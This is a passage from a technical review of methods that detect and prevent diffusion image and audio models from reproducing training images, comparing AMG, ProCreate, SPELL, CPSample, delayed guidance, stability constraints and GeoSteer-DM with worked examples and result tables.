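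The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks, which leaves about 0.28% for each step. It needs at least 359 calibration runs for a usable threshold, compared with 19 for calibration over the whole run. It is also too strict when neighbouring steps tend to give false alarms on the same runs. The table shows results averaged over five random splits of the ordinary test runs. A higher noise level means an earlier alarm.

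| Signal | Calibration | Permitted false alarms | Observed false alarms | Copies detected | Mean noise level at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian trace | Per step | 5% | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 |
| Jacobian trace | Whole run | 5% | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.4 |
| Spikiness | Per step | 5% | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.9 |
| Spikiness | Whole run | 5% | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.7 |
| Spikiness | Whole run | 10% | 9.1% | 100.0% | 9.6 |
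| Spikiness | Whole run | 20% | 20.2% | 100.0% | 14.9 |

Calibrating the whole run made the spikiness alarm go off earlier at the same permitted rate, at a mean noise level of 7.7 instead of 4.9. On this sampling schedule, 7.7 lies between the seventh and eighth of the 18 steps, near the start of the medium-noise range in which Dodson and colleagues located the copying. Most alarms may come later than this mean, however, because the schedule starts at a noise level of 80 and a few very early alarms can raise the average considerably.

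The detection rates and the false-alarm guarantee apply only to clear cases. Jing and colleagues defined copies as images with an SSCD score above 0.9 and ordinary images as those below 0.5, and excluded the 17,015 of 25,000 runs that fell in between. Many other studies would count those excluded images as copies. Calibration also requires labelled runs, so someone must first compare finished images with the training set, though the detector needs no such comparison once it is in use.

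### Early warning and certainty

When memorisation is detected at the first step, the operator can still change the prompt, choose another starting noise or correct the run. But detection at this point relies on the least evidence, since the state is still pure noise and the signal mostly reflects the prompt. In the test by Wen and colleagues, waiting for ten of the 50 steps raised the detection rate with one seed from 76% to 94%. Effective rank at the end of sampling is based on the finished image, but by then it is too late to correct the run.

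Jaziri and colleagues applied pushes to memorised runs and found that the opportunity to intervene disappears quickly. In each of 5,000 runs of about 100 steps, they located the point where the largest singular value of the Jacobian rises most sharply above the second largest. Under one fixed limit on their size, pushes prevented the copy in 96% of runs when they began ten steps before this point, 54% when they began at it and 7% when they began ten steps after it. Larger pushes worked until later in the run.

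How early to raise the alarm therefore depends on the correction that follows. A strong correction can start later, but it does more damage after a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold. A gentle correction has to start early and can tolerate more false alarms. In Jing and colleagues' results, allowing false alarms on 20% of ordinary runs instead of 5% moved the mean spikiness alarm earlier, from a noise level of 7.7 to 14.9, which is before the medium-noise range begins.

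## Steering away from known training images

An operator who holds the training images, or a list of images to protect, can compare each output with this reference set. The simplest method is rejection sampling. The operator generates an image, searches the set for a close match and, if there is one, discards the image and tries again with new starting noise. Accepted images follow the model's original distribution, restricted to images that pass the test. The sampler does not change, and each finished image needs only one search.

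The number of attempts needed to get an original image depends on how strongly the model has memorised the image behind the prompt. If a prompt returns a copy with probability $q$, the average is $1/(1-q)$ attempts, which is about 1.1 for a copy rate of 10% and 100 for a rate of 99%. Kazdan, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *CPSample* that Stable Diffusion needs dozens or even hundreds of attempts to produce an original image from the worst prompts.

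Steering methods push the sample away from protected images as it forms, so that the first attempt is more likely to succeed. Rejection sampling is a useful baseline for judging them. A steering method that takes as much compute as several retries is worthwhile only for prompts where retries keep failing.

### Anti-memorisation guidance

Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, proposed anti-memorisation guidance (AMG), which runs a check at every sampling step:

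1. Compute the denoised estimate and, in a latent model, decode it into pixels.
2. Find the training image most similar to it.
3. Compare their similarity $S_t$ with a threshold $\lambda_t$ for that step.
4. If the similarity is above the threshold, alter the noise prediction. Otherwise, take the ordinary step.

The threshold has to change during the run because early estimates don't closely resemble any training image. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the similarity measure depends on the distance from the estimate to its nearest training image, divided by the average distance to its 50 nearest. A finished image counts as a copy if this ratio is below 0.7. AMG intervenes when the ratio falls below about 0.975 at high noise, and this threshold drops to 0.75 by the end of the run. It therefore acts early on even when the estimate is only slightly closer to one training image than to its other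 near neighbours, and at every step it acts before the estimate would count as a copy.

When the threshold is exceeded, AMG adds three terms to the guided noise prediction $\epsilon_g$:

$$\epsilon'=\epsilon_g-a_1(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-a_2(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)+k_3\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}S_t .$$

Despecification guidance, the term with $a_1$, weakens the user's prompt. Caption deduplication guidance, the term with $a_2$, takes the caption of the nearest training image, computes the prediction $\epsilon_n$ for it and moves away from that prediction. Both strengths grow with the similarity, up to a limit:

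$$a_1=\max(\min(k_1S_t,\;g-1),0),\qquad a_2=\max(\min(k_2S_t,\;g-1-a_1),0).$$

Suppose the guidance scale $g$ is 7, the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 6, and the similarity is 0.5. Then $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 3. If the neighbour's caption is the same as the user's prompt, the two terms together reduce the guidance scale from 7 to 1, which leaves the plain prompted prediction. The limits prevent the scale from falling further. Because the prompted prediction can point to a memorised image, these two terms cannot guarantee that the sampler avoids one.

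Dissimilarity guidance, the term with $k_3$, acts directly on the similarity. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}S_t$ points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy state would raise the similarity fastest. A sampler removes predicted noise, so adding this gradient to the noise prediction moves the next state in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient requires differentiating through the similarity measure, the decoder and the diffusion network.

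Chen and colleagues tested AMG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 deterministic DDIM steps. They used LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, as the reference set. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better.

| Version | Outputs with SSCD above 0.5 | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AMG | 44.85% | 28.04 | 106.41 |
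| All three terms | 0.00% | 26.98 | 99.12 |
| All three terms, stronger | 0.00% | 26.72 | 100.45 |
| Without dissimilarity | 31.62% | 27.18 | 87.10 |
| Without caption deduplication | 0.00% | 26.67 | 119.13 |
| Without despecification | 0.00% | 26.17 | 120.48 |

The gradient prevents most of the copies. The two prompt-based terms prevent fewer than a third, but combining them with the gradient improves image quality, presumably because the gradient can then be weaker.

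With AMG, a CIFAR-10 model using a 250-step stochastic DDPM sampler also produced no detected copies. The copy rate had been 0.93% without class labels and 1.53% with them, and FID improved slightly in both cases. Applying the guidance at every step, without a threshold, also prevented copies but raised FID from 7.44 to 257.27. With a constant threshold, detection came too late in some runs, and 0.04% of outputs were still copies. Chen and colleagues show two cases of late detection in which the guidance lowered the similarity score by adding noise to the background of the image.

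### When the steering score is also the judge

Those two cases illustrate a general weakness. In the Stable Diffusion test, AMG lowers the same SSCD score that is used to decide whether the output is a copy. With the standard setting, the highest score was 0.47, and 7% of outputs scored between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold. These images may look sufficiently different to a person, but the zero in the table does not establish that. The stronger setting lowered the highest score to 0.39 with little added downside, which is better evidence that the outputs are not copies.

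The search can also miss copied images. LAION-5B is too large to compare every image with the output by SSCD, so Chen and colleagues retrieve the 1,000 images closest to the output according to CLIP, a network that groups images mainly by content, and compute SSCD only for those. They measure the copy rate the same way. If a copied training image is not among the 1,000, the guidance does not steer away from it and the evaluation does not count it.

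Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) later applied AMG to Stable Audio Open, a text-to-audio model, in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*. From 6,000 training tracks, they selected 60 that the model was likely to have memorised. Average similarity to the training data fell from 0.69 to 0.40 when measured with CLAP, the audio network that supplied the gradient. It fell only from 0.95 to 0.89 when measured with MERT, a network that played no part in the steering. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that some of the improvement is specific to CLAP.

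Agreement with the prompt also fell further than in the image experiments, from 0.32 to 0.14, although measures of audio quality mostly improved. Dissimilarity guidance alone reduced similarity almost as much, to 0.41, with agreement at 0.20. Despecification alone changed neither figure. Adding the other terms to dissimilarity guidance therefore lowered agreement further for almost no extra reduction in similarity, whereas in Chen and colleagues' test they had improved the trade-off.

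In *ProCreate, Don't Reproduce!*, Lu, Teehan and Ren (2024) describe a method from the same year as AMG that also follows a gradient away from the closest reference image. Its evaluation was more independent than AMG's because ProCreate measures closeness with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, while copies are counted with SSCD. At each sampling step, ProCreate runs five DDIM steps ahead to get a sharper estimate of the final image, then differentiates through the result. They generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 DDIM steps and prompts from a set of 12 million training images. ProCreate reduced the share of outputs above the SSCD threshold by more than half, and FID improved from 1.38 to 1.14.

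Halving the number of copies is a much weaker result than AMG's result of zero copies. The choice of judge can explain only part of the gap, because the prompts, reference sets and guidance strengths also differ. Lu and colleagues also show a copy that survived because the guidance was too weak and an image that was damaged because the guidance was too strong.

ProCreate is also slow. Generation time rose from 3.1 to 37.0 seconds per image, so the ordinary sampler could make about 12 images in the time ProCreate makes one. Retrying with the ordinary sampler would be faster on average for any prompt that returns copies less than about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not report the running time of AMG, which needs a search at every step and a gradient whenever it intervenes.

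### Sparse repellency

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, replace the similarity gradient with a geometric rule. Their method, sparse repellency (SPELL), surrounds each protected image $z_k$ with a ball of radius $r$ in the space where the model works, usually the latent space. If the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ is outside every ball, the sampler continues as usual. If it is inside one, SPELL moves it straight out from the centre to the surface. The total correction is

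$$\Delta=\sum_k \max\!\left(\frac{r}{\|\hat x_0-z_k\|}-1,\;0\right)(\hat x_0-z_k).$$

Suppose a protected image is at the origin, the radius is 60 and the denoised estimate is (27, 36). The estimate is 45 from the protected image, so the factor is $60/45-1=1/3$ and the correction is (9, 12), which has length 15. The corrected estimate is (36, 48), exactly 60 from the protected image. The correction would be zero for an estimate at distance 60 or more.

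The sampler then moves only part of the way towards the corrected estimate. In a deterministic step from noise level 10 to noise level 8, it covers a fifth of the distance, so the correction moves the state by 3. The network computes a new estimate from there, and SPELL repeats the check. An operator can multiply the correction by a factor such as 1.6 so that the estimates leave the ball sooner. The rule uses only the estimate that the sampler has already computed and does not differentiate through any network.

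If the balls do not overlap, moving the estimate out of one cannot put it inside another. At the last step, the sampler adds no noise and returns the corrected estimate, so the finished image lies outside every ball. This assumes the search finds every ball containing the estimate and the correction stays active until the end.

The rule can fail when balls overlap. For example, if two protected points are at −1 and +1, each with a radius of 1.5, and the estimate is at 0, one ball pushes the estimate by +0.5 and the other by −0.5, so it stays at 0, inside both. Near-duplicate training images, which are especially prone to being copied, produce such overlaps. Kirchhof and colleagues saw no such cancellation in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

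They also warn that the denoised estimate equals the average outcome of the remaining run only when the sampler is the stochastic reverse process. With an ODE solver, an early correction may therefore be based on a wrong estimate of the final image. The last step still produces the corrected estimate with either kind of sampler.

To test protection at scale, Kirchhof and colleagues treated all 1.2 million ImageNet training images as protected, set the radius to 60 and generated 50,000 images with a class-conditional model. They call this model EDMv2 in their table but MDTv2 in their text. They derive the method for a stochastic sampler, and their published algorithm adds noise at each step. An index divides the protected images into 1,131 cells of about 1,100 images each, and SPELL searches only the cells closest to the estimate. Precision measures how realistic the outputs are, and recall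 measures how much of the variety in real validation images the outputs cover.

| Cells searched | Outputs inside a ball | Precision | Recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL off | 7.60% | 0.792 | 0.242 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.08% | 0.792 | 0.181 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.777 | 0.162 | 7.79 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.768 | 0.160 | 13.54 |

Even the widest search left about 80 of the 50,000 images inside a ball. Searching more cells steadily reduced this number, which suggests that missed neighbours explain most of the remaining cases. Recall fell by a third, partly because some validation images lie inside the balls around training images. Searching takes up almost all the extra time. With a small reference set, SPELL added only 0.01 seconds to a generation time of 2.93 seconds.

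Rejection sampling would have been faster in this experiment. If retries are independent, a rate of 7.6% means that each finished image takes an average of 1.08 attempts, or 2.6 seconds of generation plus one search. The experiment shows that SPELL can handle a large reference set, but not that it is the best choice for a model that rarely copies. Its advantage should be greatest for strongly memorised prompts, which this test did not include.

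The ball test also differs from the copy tests described earlier because distance in latent space mainly reflects colour and composition. It can rule out an original picture whose layout is similar to a training image's, and it may miss a mirrored or shifted copy. The right radius also depends on the model. When Kirchhof and colleagues used SPELL to make images for the same prompt differ from one another, they chose a radius of 20 for one model and 200 for another.

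In those diversity experiments, SPELL unexpectedly increased the number of stock-photo watermarks, which appeared on 105 of 1,600 images with it and 62 without it. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, a watermark can increase an image's distance from similar images that lack one, so adding one is an easy way to move a sample out of a ball. A second model showed a smaller increase that could be due to chance. Like the background noise in AMG, a watermark can lower an image's measured similarity to others without making it much more original.

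In the diversity experiments, most corrections came early. Only 21% of runs still needed one 40% of the way through sampling, and the correction was usually less than 5% of the size of the score. *Wildfire Spread Scenarios* (2026) relies on this pattern when it uses SPELL to vary predicted maps of fire spread. It applies SPELL only at high-noise steps, so that the model has time to repair any damage. This is reasonable for increasing variety, but a protected image could come back after the corrections stop, and the guarantee at the last step no longer applies.

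### CPSample

Kazdan and colleagues' classifier-protected sampling (CPSample) needs no search during sampling, because a separate classifier stores the information needed to recognise training images. The operator gives each training image a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the classifier to predict it from noised versions of the image. Because the labels follow no pattern, the classifier can succeed only by memorising individual images. High confidence in either label is therefore a sign that the sample is close to a training image.

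During sampling, the operator sets a threshold $\tau$ and a strength $\gamma$. If the classifier gives a label $y$ a probability below $\tau$, it is very confident in the other label, and CPSample pushes the sample towards $y$:

$$\epsilon'=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\gamma\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

With $\tau=0.001$, for example, the sampler pushes a sample towards label 0 if it receives label 1 with probability 0.9995, but not if the probability is 0.99. The labels are unrelated to the image's content, so the push does not favour any particular kind of picture, whereas a push towards a label such as "cat" or "dog" would change the subject.

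A lemma in the paper likens the result to rejection sampling. It rests on three assumptions about the classifier and the finished images:

- The classifier's probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images.
- It gives every clean training image its assigned label with probability above $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa<1/2$.
- With probability above $1-\nu$, CPSample produces an image for which the classifier's probability lies between $m$ and $1-m$.

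If the radius $\rho$ is smaller than $(1/2-\kappa)/L$ and $m=\kappa+L\rho$, the lemma gives a probability above $1-\nu$ that the output is more than $\rho$ from every training image. By the first two assumptions, the classifier's confidence within $\rho$ of a training image is at least $1-\kappa-L\rho=1-m$, and the third assumption makes outputs with that much confidence rare.

For instance, let $\kappa=0.05$, $L=0.1$ and $\rho=2$, so that $m=0.25$. Every image within 2 of a training image then has a confidence of at least 75%. If 99% of outputs have a confidence below 75%, at least 99% are more than 2 away from every training image.

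The lemma depends most on its third assumption, which already supposes that the steering works. The Lipschitz constant $L$ may also be large, because a classifier that memorises arbitrary labels may have to change its answer abruptly between neighbouring images. With $L=100$ instead of 0.1, the radius in the example would have to be below 0.0045. There is also a gap between the lemma and the experiments. Kazdan and colleagues report a classifier loss below 0.05, and a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the correct label. A training image recognised with 95% confidence would not trigger a threshold of 0.001. Kazdan and colleagues describe the assumptions as relatively strong and offer the lemma as intuition, not as a practical guarantee.

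CPSample also only partly resembles rejection sampling. Both can bound the probability of generating an image near a training image, but rejection sampling leaves the relative frequencies of all other images unchanged, and the lemma does not show that CPSample does the same.

For the main experiments, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on subsets of 1,000 images so that copies would be common enough to count. They sampled with 1,000 DDIM steps and measured cosine similarity between image features, with a different threshold for each dataset. Steering reduced the share of outputs above the threshold from 6.25% to 0.00% on CIFAR-10, from 12.5% to 0.10% on CelebA face photographs, and from 0.73% to 0.04% on photographs of churches. Steering and evaluation used different networks, so the reduction did not come simply from optimising the test measure.

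The first version of *CPSample* (Kazdan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 FID of 3.17 for ordinary DDIM and 4.14 with the settings used in the copy test, but 139.6 with a strength of 100 and a threshold of 0.49. Training the classifier took hours for 1,000 images and up to a week for the larger sets. Once trained, it increased Stable Diffusion's generation time only from 23.9 to 26.1 seconds per image.

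Scale is the main obstacle. The largest set that Kazdan and colleagues protected had 180,000 images, and they expect random labels for larger sets to be harder to memorise without a steep classifier. Exact duplicates are also a problem, because two copies of an image may receive opposite labels. The 2025 version addresses this by giving the same label to images that the classifier still gets wrong after training.

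The evidence for text-to-image models is limited to three Stable Diffusion examples, with thresholds and strengths chosen for each and a guidance scale of only 1.5. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed for prompts protect better in this setting. The first version of their paper also reports that protection was unreliable across seeds and at higher guidance scales.

### Finding and listing the images to avoid

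AMG, ProCreate and SPELL need the reference images, or descriptors of them, whenever they generate. Kazdan and colleagues consider this impractical outside research. A developer can provide access to the images on its own servers, but someone who downloads only the model's weights usually has no such access. LAION-5B was an exception because it had a public search index. CPSample needs the images only while training its classifier, which the developer could then distribute with the model.

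Searching billions of images at every step requires shortcuts, and each shortcut misses different copies. ProCreate keeps only the 10,000 reference images whose captions best match the prompt, so it can miss a copied image with an unrelated caption. SPELL searches only some cells of its index, so it can miss a close image in another cell. SPELL's slowest setting added 11 seconds per image for 1.2 million protected images, and LAION-5B is more than 4,000 times larger. An operator could save time by searching only when a detector that needs no training images flags a possible copy, but the system would then also miss any copies the detector missed.

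Using a short list of protected images avoids most of the search. With AMG, a user can supply the addresses of particular images to avoid. The model can still copy any training image that is not on the list, and a push away from one version of a photograph may lead to another, unlisted version. Even SPELL's guarantee applies only to a chosen distance from the listed images, so it does not rule out a copied face or logo in a new scene.

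*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) argues that repulsion alone can harm image quality because it does not guide the sampler towards a good result. Its method, GUARD, also steers the sampler towards a safe alternative. This alternative is a noise prediction for a prompt, so the operator does not have to supply a target image.

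## Correcting the sampling step without the training images

A sampler can steer away from particular images only if it has access to them or to a classifier trained on them. Without a reference set, an operator can still use differences between memorised and ordinary runs: in a memorised run, the guidance gap is larger, the latent moves further at each step, and the network's response to small changes is concentrated in one direction. Researchers have built corrections that reduce each of these differences, expecting this to prevent the copy. None of these corrections compares the sample with the copied image, so a run can look normal by the chosen measure and still produce a copy.

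### Withholding guidance until the gap falls

In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) started sampling memorised prompts with the guidance scale at zero, so that the prompt had no effect on the image, and switched guidance on partway through. Switching early reproduced the memorised image, while switching later produced a new image that still fitted the prompt. Their sampler counts down from timestep 1,000 to 0 in 50 steps of 20. In one example, switching guidance on at timestep 779 reproduced the memorised image, but switching it on one step later, at timestep 759, did not.

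An attraction basin is the set of states from which guided sampling almost always ends near a particular training image. The definition assumes that guidance stays on, so a run inside the basin can still leave if the sampler stops applying guidance. The definition of a memorisation basin is stricter, because no permitted push can move a run out of it.

The size of the guidance gap indicates when a run has left the attraction basin. If the sampler withholds guidance from a memorised prompt, the gap starts high and drops sharply just before guidance becomes safe. If guidance is on from the beginning, the gap stays high throughout, so the drop is detectable only while the sampler withholds guidance.

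In a Stable Diffusion 2.1 model fine-tuned on 10,000 images, the drop came near timestep 500 in every run, and Jain and colleagues simply started guidance there. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the timing depends on both the prompt and the starting noise. Two of their examples have drops near timesteps 800 and 650. For this model, the sampler finds the moment as it runs:

1. Take each step with the unprompted prediction, and record the squared length of the guidance gap.
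2. Compare the three most recent values.
3. If the middle value is the smallest, apply full guidance from this step to the end.

If the recorded values are 90, 85, 30 and 34, guidance starts at the fourth step. However, the rule sets no minimum size for the drop, so the values 90, 89 and 90 would also trigger it. A small early fluctuation could therefore start guidance while the run is still inside the attraction basin.

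If the drop comes late, only a few guided steps remain, and the finished image may have little to do with the prompt. Jain and colleagues make the drop happen earlier with opposite guidance, which uses a negative guidance scale until the switch. In the earlier example with the memorised image at +1, ordinary guidance gives a first denoised estimate of 7.5, withholding guidance gives 0, and opposite guidance gives −7.5. The sampler thus moves away from the memorised image using only the network's prediction for the prompt.

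The table shows results for three models. Mean SSCD is the average similarity to the training images, and one output in twenty scores above the 95th percentile. CLIP scores here and below are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Guidance before the switch | Mean SSCD | 95th percentile | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on 10,000 images | Ordinary | – | 0.650 | 30.27 |
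| | None | – | 0.286 | 29.76 |
| | Opposite | – | 0.381 | 30.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned with 200 duplicated images | Ordinary | 0.551 | 0.798 | 31.05 |
| | None | 0.287 | 0.589 | 30.20 |
| | Opposite | 0.284 | 0.692 | 29.10 |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 500 memorised prompts | Ordinary | 0.551 | 0.926 | 31.44 |
| | None | 0.300 | 0.872 | 28.97 |
| | Opposite | 0.261 | 0.868 | 28.73 |

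On the model fine-tuned with 10,000 images, similarity fell sharply and the images matched their prompts almost as well as before. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 was harder to correct. Opposite guidance halved the mean similarity, but one output in twenty still scored above 0.868, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. The mean doesn't show how much the results vary between prompts, as the correction seems to work completely on some and hardly at all on others.

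On the same 500 prompts, an older method that reduces the network's attention to particular words did better on every measure, with a mean of 0.254, a 95th percentile of 0.672 and a CLIP score of 31.10. But it lowered the 95th percentile only to 0.603 on the model fine-tuned with 10,000 images. Memorisation in that model does not depend on a few trigger words, so changing the timing of guidance works better. Jain and colleagues also delayed guidance in a model fine-tuned on images from ten object classes. Starting guidance at timestep 700 lowered the 95th percentile from 0.370 to 0.302 and improved FID from 43.4 to 38.9.

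Their rule needs a separate detector because an ordinary prompt's gap is low and nearly flat, with no drop to find. PRSS, the method Chen, Liu, Shah and Xu (2025) present in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, uses ordinary guidance until its detector fires, then changes the guidance equation. Prompt re-anchoring steers guidance away from the memorised prompt, and a semantic search supplies a differently worded prompt to steer towards. Jain and colleagues' sampler temporarily ignores the prompt, whereas the substitute in PRSS is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The result depends on whether the search finds wording that keeps the meaning without triggering the same image.

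### Limiting the length of the step

Huang and colleagues pair their update z-score with a correction called stability-constrained sampling, which leaves the prompt and the guidance scale unchanged but limits how far they can move the latent. To establish what is normal, the operator generates images from 50 ordinary prompts and records the lengths of the latent $z_t$, the update $\delta_t$ and the denoised estimate $\hat z_0$ at every step. The stable range for each length is its mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

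During a new run, the sampler then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the usual step, and compute z-scores for the lengths of the update and the denoised estimate.
2. If both z-scores exceed 3 at the same step within the first ten steps, treat the run as memorised. Otherwise, leave it alone.
3. Classify the case by the z-score of the denoised estimate at that step. A value up to 14 is mild, and a higher value is strong.
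4. In a mild case, rescale the denoised estimate during the first ten steps whenever both z-scores exceed 3. For the whole run, return the latent to its stable range whenever the update leaves its own.
5. In a strong case, rescale the denoised estimate at every step where its z-score exceeds 3, and keep both the latent and the update within their stable ranges.

The rescaling gives the denoised estimate the mean length $m_0$ that ordinary runs have at the same step:

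$$\hat z_0\leftarrow\frac{m_0}{\|\hat z_0\|}\,\hat z_0 .$$

Suppose ordinary estimates have a mean length of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. An estimate of length 150 has a z-score of 10, which is a mild case, so the sampler multiplies the estimate by two thirds. An estimate of length 200 has a z-score of 20, which is a strong case, so the sampler halves the estimate. In both cases, the sampler then computes the next latent from the corrected estimate.

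Rescaling does not change the direction of the estimate, so an estimate that points towards a memorised image still does so after the correction. The likely benefit is that less of the memorised image enters the latent at each early step, which leaves more room for other content to form. Huang and colleagues do not prove that this prevents copying.

Their theory concerns the false alarms instead. They argue that an ordinary run stays within its stable range at all steps with high probability, and bound the chance that it leaves by $2T e^{-\gamma^2/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the width of the range in standard deviations. At the settings they use, 50 steps and a width of 3, the bound is 1.11, which gives no assurance because any probability is at most 1.

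The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Huang and colleagues generated one image for each of 500 memorised prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50 DDIM steps. They also tested older corrections on the same prompts.

| Correction | Copy rate | CLIP score | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 32.33 | 198.0 | 1.744 |
| Reduced attention to particular words | 29.2% | 31.65 | 186.7 | 2.882 |
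| Opposite guidance until the gap falls | 9.4% | 28.51 | 144.3 | 3.426 |
| Stability constraints | 0.0% | 29.03 | 157.8 | 1.757 |

The stability constraints removed every detected copy and added 0.013 seconds per image, less than 1% of the generation time. They also lowered mean SSCD from 0.519 to 0.074, so the outputs were generally well below the detection threshold. With no copies detected in 500 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (95% confidence). The test used one fixed seed, so it does not show how reliably the method works when the same prompt is run many times.

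Prompt fidelity fell by 3.3 points. Opposite guidance lost slightly more fidelity and left more copies. It had the lowest FID in the table, although Huang and colleagues claim the lowest for their own method. Opposite guidance took almost exactly twice as long as ordinary sampling, while Jain and colleagues measured no extra time. The difference probably comes from the detection stage, for which Jain and colleagues suggest either checking the gap at the first step, which adds almost no time, or making one complete run for detection and another for correction.

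The comparison partly measures the detectors as well as the corrections, because Huang and colleagues applied an older method's correction only to the runs its own detector flagged, if it came with one. This effect is clearest on a model fine-tuned with 200 heavily duplicated images, where reducing attention to particular words gave the same scores as no correction, presumably because its detector flagged nothing. Stability constraints lowered this model's copy rate from 54.5% to 1.5% and its CLIP score from 31.53 to 29.94. Memorisation was weaker in the fine-tuned model, and a correction that depends on unusually long steps has less to act on in such cases.

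Whether an extra constraint helps depends on whether the case is mild or strong. In mild cases, rescaling the estimate and limiting the latent removed the copied content and preserved image quality. When Huang and colleagues also limited the update, quality fell and traces of the memorised image returned. They suggest that the extra limit disrupts denoising. Strong cases needed the limit on the update, because without it the structure of the memorised image remained and the picture looked poor. The evidence is example images rather than copy rates, but it explains why the method has to distinguish mild cases from strong ones. A run misclassified by the threshold of 14 could receive a correction that preserves part of the copy.

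### Reflecting the step

A correction can also change the direction of a step while keeping its length, as Jaziri and colleagues do with GeoSteer-DM. The method uses the Jacobian of the noise prediction, whose leading singular direction at any state is the one in which a small change to the state changes the prediction most. This direction separates sharply from the others around the point where a memorised run becomes hard to redirect. GeoSteer-DM reverses the part of the step that lies along this direction.

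To isolate the network's contribution, the method writes the next state as $a+\delta$. The anchor $a$ is where the sampler would go if the network predicted zero noise, and $\delta$ is the displacement caused by the actual prediction. If $v$ is the leading singular direction, with length 1, the corrected displacement is

$$\delta'=\delta-2\,(v^\top\delta)\,v=(I-2vv^\top)\,\delta .$$

For example, let $v=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(0.35,\,10)$. The reflection gives $(-0.35,\,10)$, which has the same length but is turned by 4 degrees. The median turn in the DDIM experiments is also 4 degrees, and the displacement's component along $v$ there is about 3.5% of its length. For a deterministic DDIM step, reflecting the displacement is the same as reflecting the noise prediction. The sampler moves to the corrected state, computes a new Jacobian there and repeats the procedure.

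Jaziri and colleagues first tested the method on their unconditional face model. Its images are 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, so the Jacobian has about a million entries and they could compute it exactly. They generated 500 images with and without the correction from the same starting noise, and counted copies with the ratio test. Correcting the last 39 of 99 steps with DDIM reduced the copy rate from 51.6% to 7.6%. Correcting 70 of 99 steps with rectified flow reduced it from 60.2% to 8.0%.

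A control experiment by Jaziri and colleagues shows that the direction of the turn matters. They turned each displacement by the same angle as GeoSteer-DM, but in a random plane, and the copy rate barely changed, at 50.8% with DDIM and 58.6% with rectified flow. GeoSteer-DM turns each displacement away from the leading direction, and this did redirect runs that were heading for copies.

Image quality fell, however. FID rose from 47.2 to 61.3 with DDIM and from 33.5 to 42.5 with rectified flow. Jaziri and colleagues point out that removing copies can worsen FID, because exact copies can lower the score when the comparison set consists of similar face photographs. But the correction also raised FID from 64.9 to 74.0 at an early stage of training, when only 1.4% of DDIM outputs were copies. That is too few to account for the change, which suggests that steering itself damages some images or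 makes them less varied.

Exact Jacobians are too large for most models, so the operator has to approximate the leading direction. A sketch does this by multiplying the Jacobian by a small matrix, which keeps only a few combinations of its rows. The method depends on a good estimate of the direction. In a comparison that combined six stages of training, 3.0% of outputs were still copies with DDIM and 6.3% with rectified flow when the full Jacobian was used. These rates rose to 10.0% and 14.0% with a 64-row sketch, and to 18.0% and 32.7% with eight rows.

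For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Jaziri and colleagues use the guidance gap in place of the full noise prediction. They look for the direction in latent space along which a small change alters the gap most, reflect the gap across it and reduce the gap to 70% of its size:

$$\epsilon_g=\epsilon_\varnothing+7.5\times0.7\,(I-2vv^\top)(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

The correction leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged. The method finds $v$ by power iteration, which avoids building the Jacobian. Each round measures how the gap changes along a trial direction, maps this change back through the transposed Jacobian and normalises the result to get the next trial direction. Repeating this turns the trial direction towards the leading direction. The sampler runs five rounds at the first step and two at each of the next 17, or 39 in total. Each round evaluates the gap at two nearby states and differentiates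 through the network. This adds 78 evaluations of the gap to the 50 in an ordinary run, so the correction more than doubles the computation.

Jaziri and colleagues generated four images for each of 500 memorised prompts, using deterministic DDIM. The copy rate fell from 30.3% to 9.6%, so about 190 of the 2,000 images were still copies. The CLIP score fell from 27.9 to 26.2, and FID improved from 119.4 to 102.7.

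Because this version also weakens guidance, a smaller test separated the two changes. On strongly memorised prompts with a copy rate of 93.3%, weakening guidance alone prevented no copies. Reflection alone lowered the rate to 60.0%, and the combination lowered it to 66.7%, so most runs still ended in copies. The improvement therefore comes from reflection, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13 to 60 percentage points for the fall due to reflection alone.

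### Correcting part of the image or part of the network

The corrections so far act on the whole latent, but sometimes a model copies only part of an image. For example, it might reproduce an interior but change the colour of the walls. These corrections then also alter content that was never memorised. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) maps the copied region and concentrates an existing correction there.

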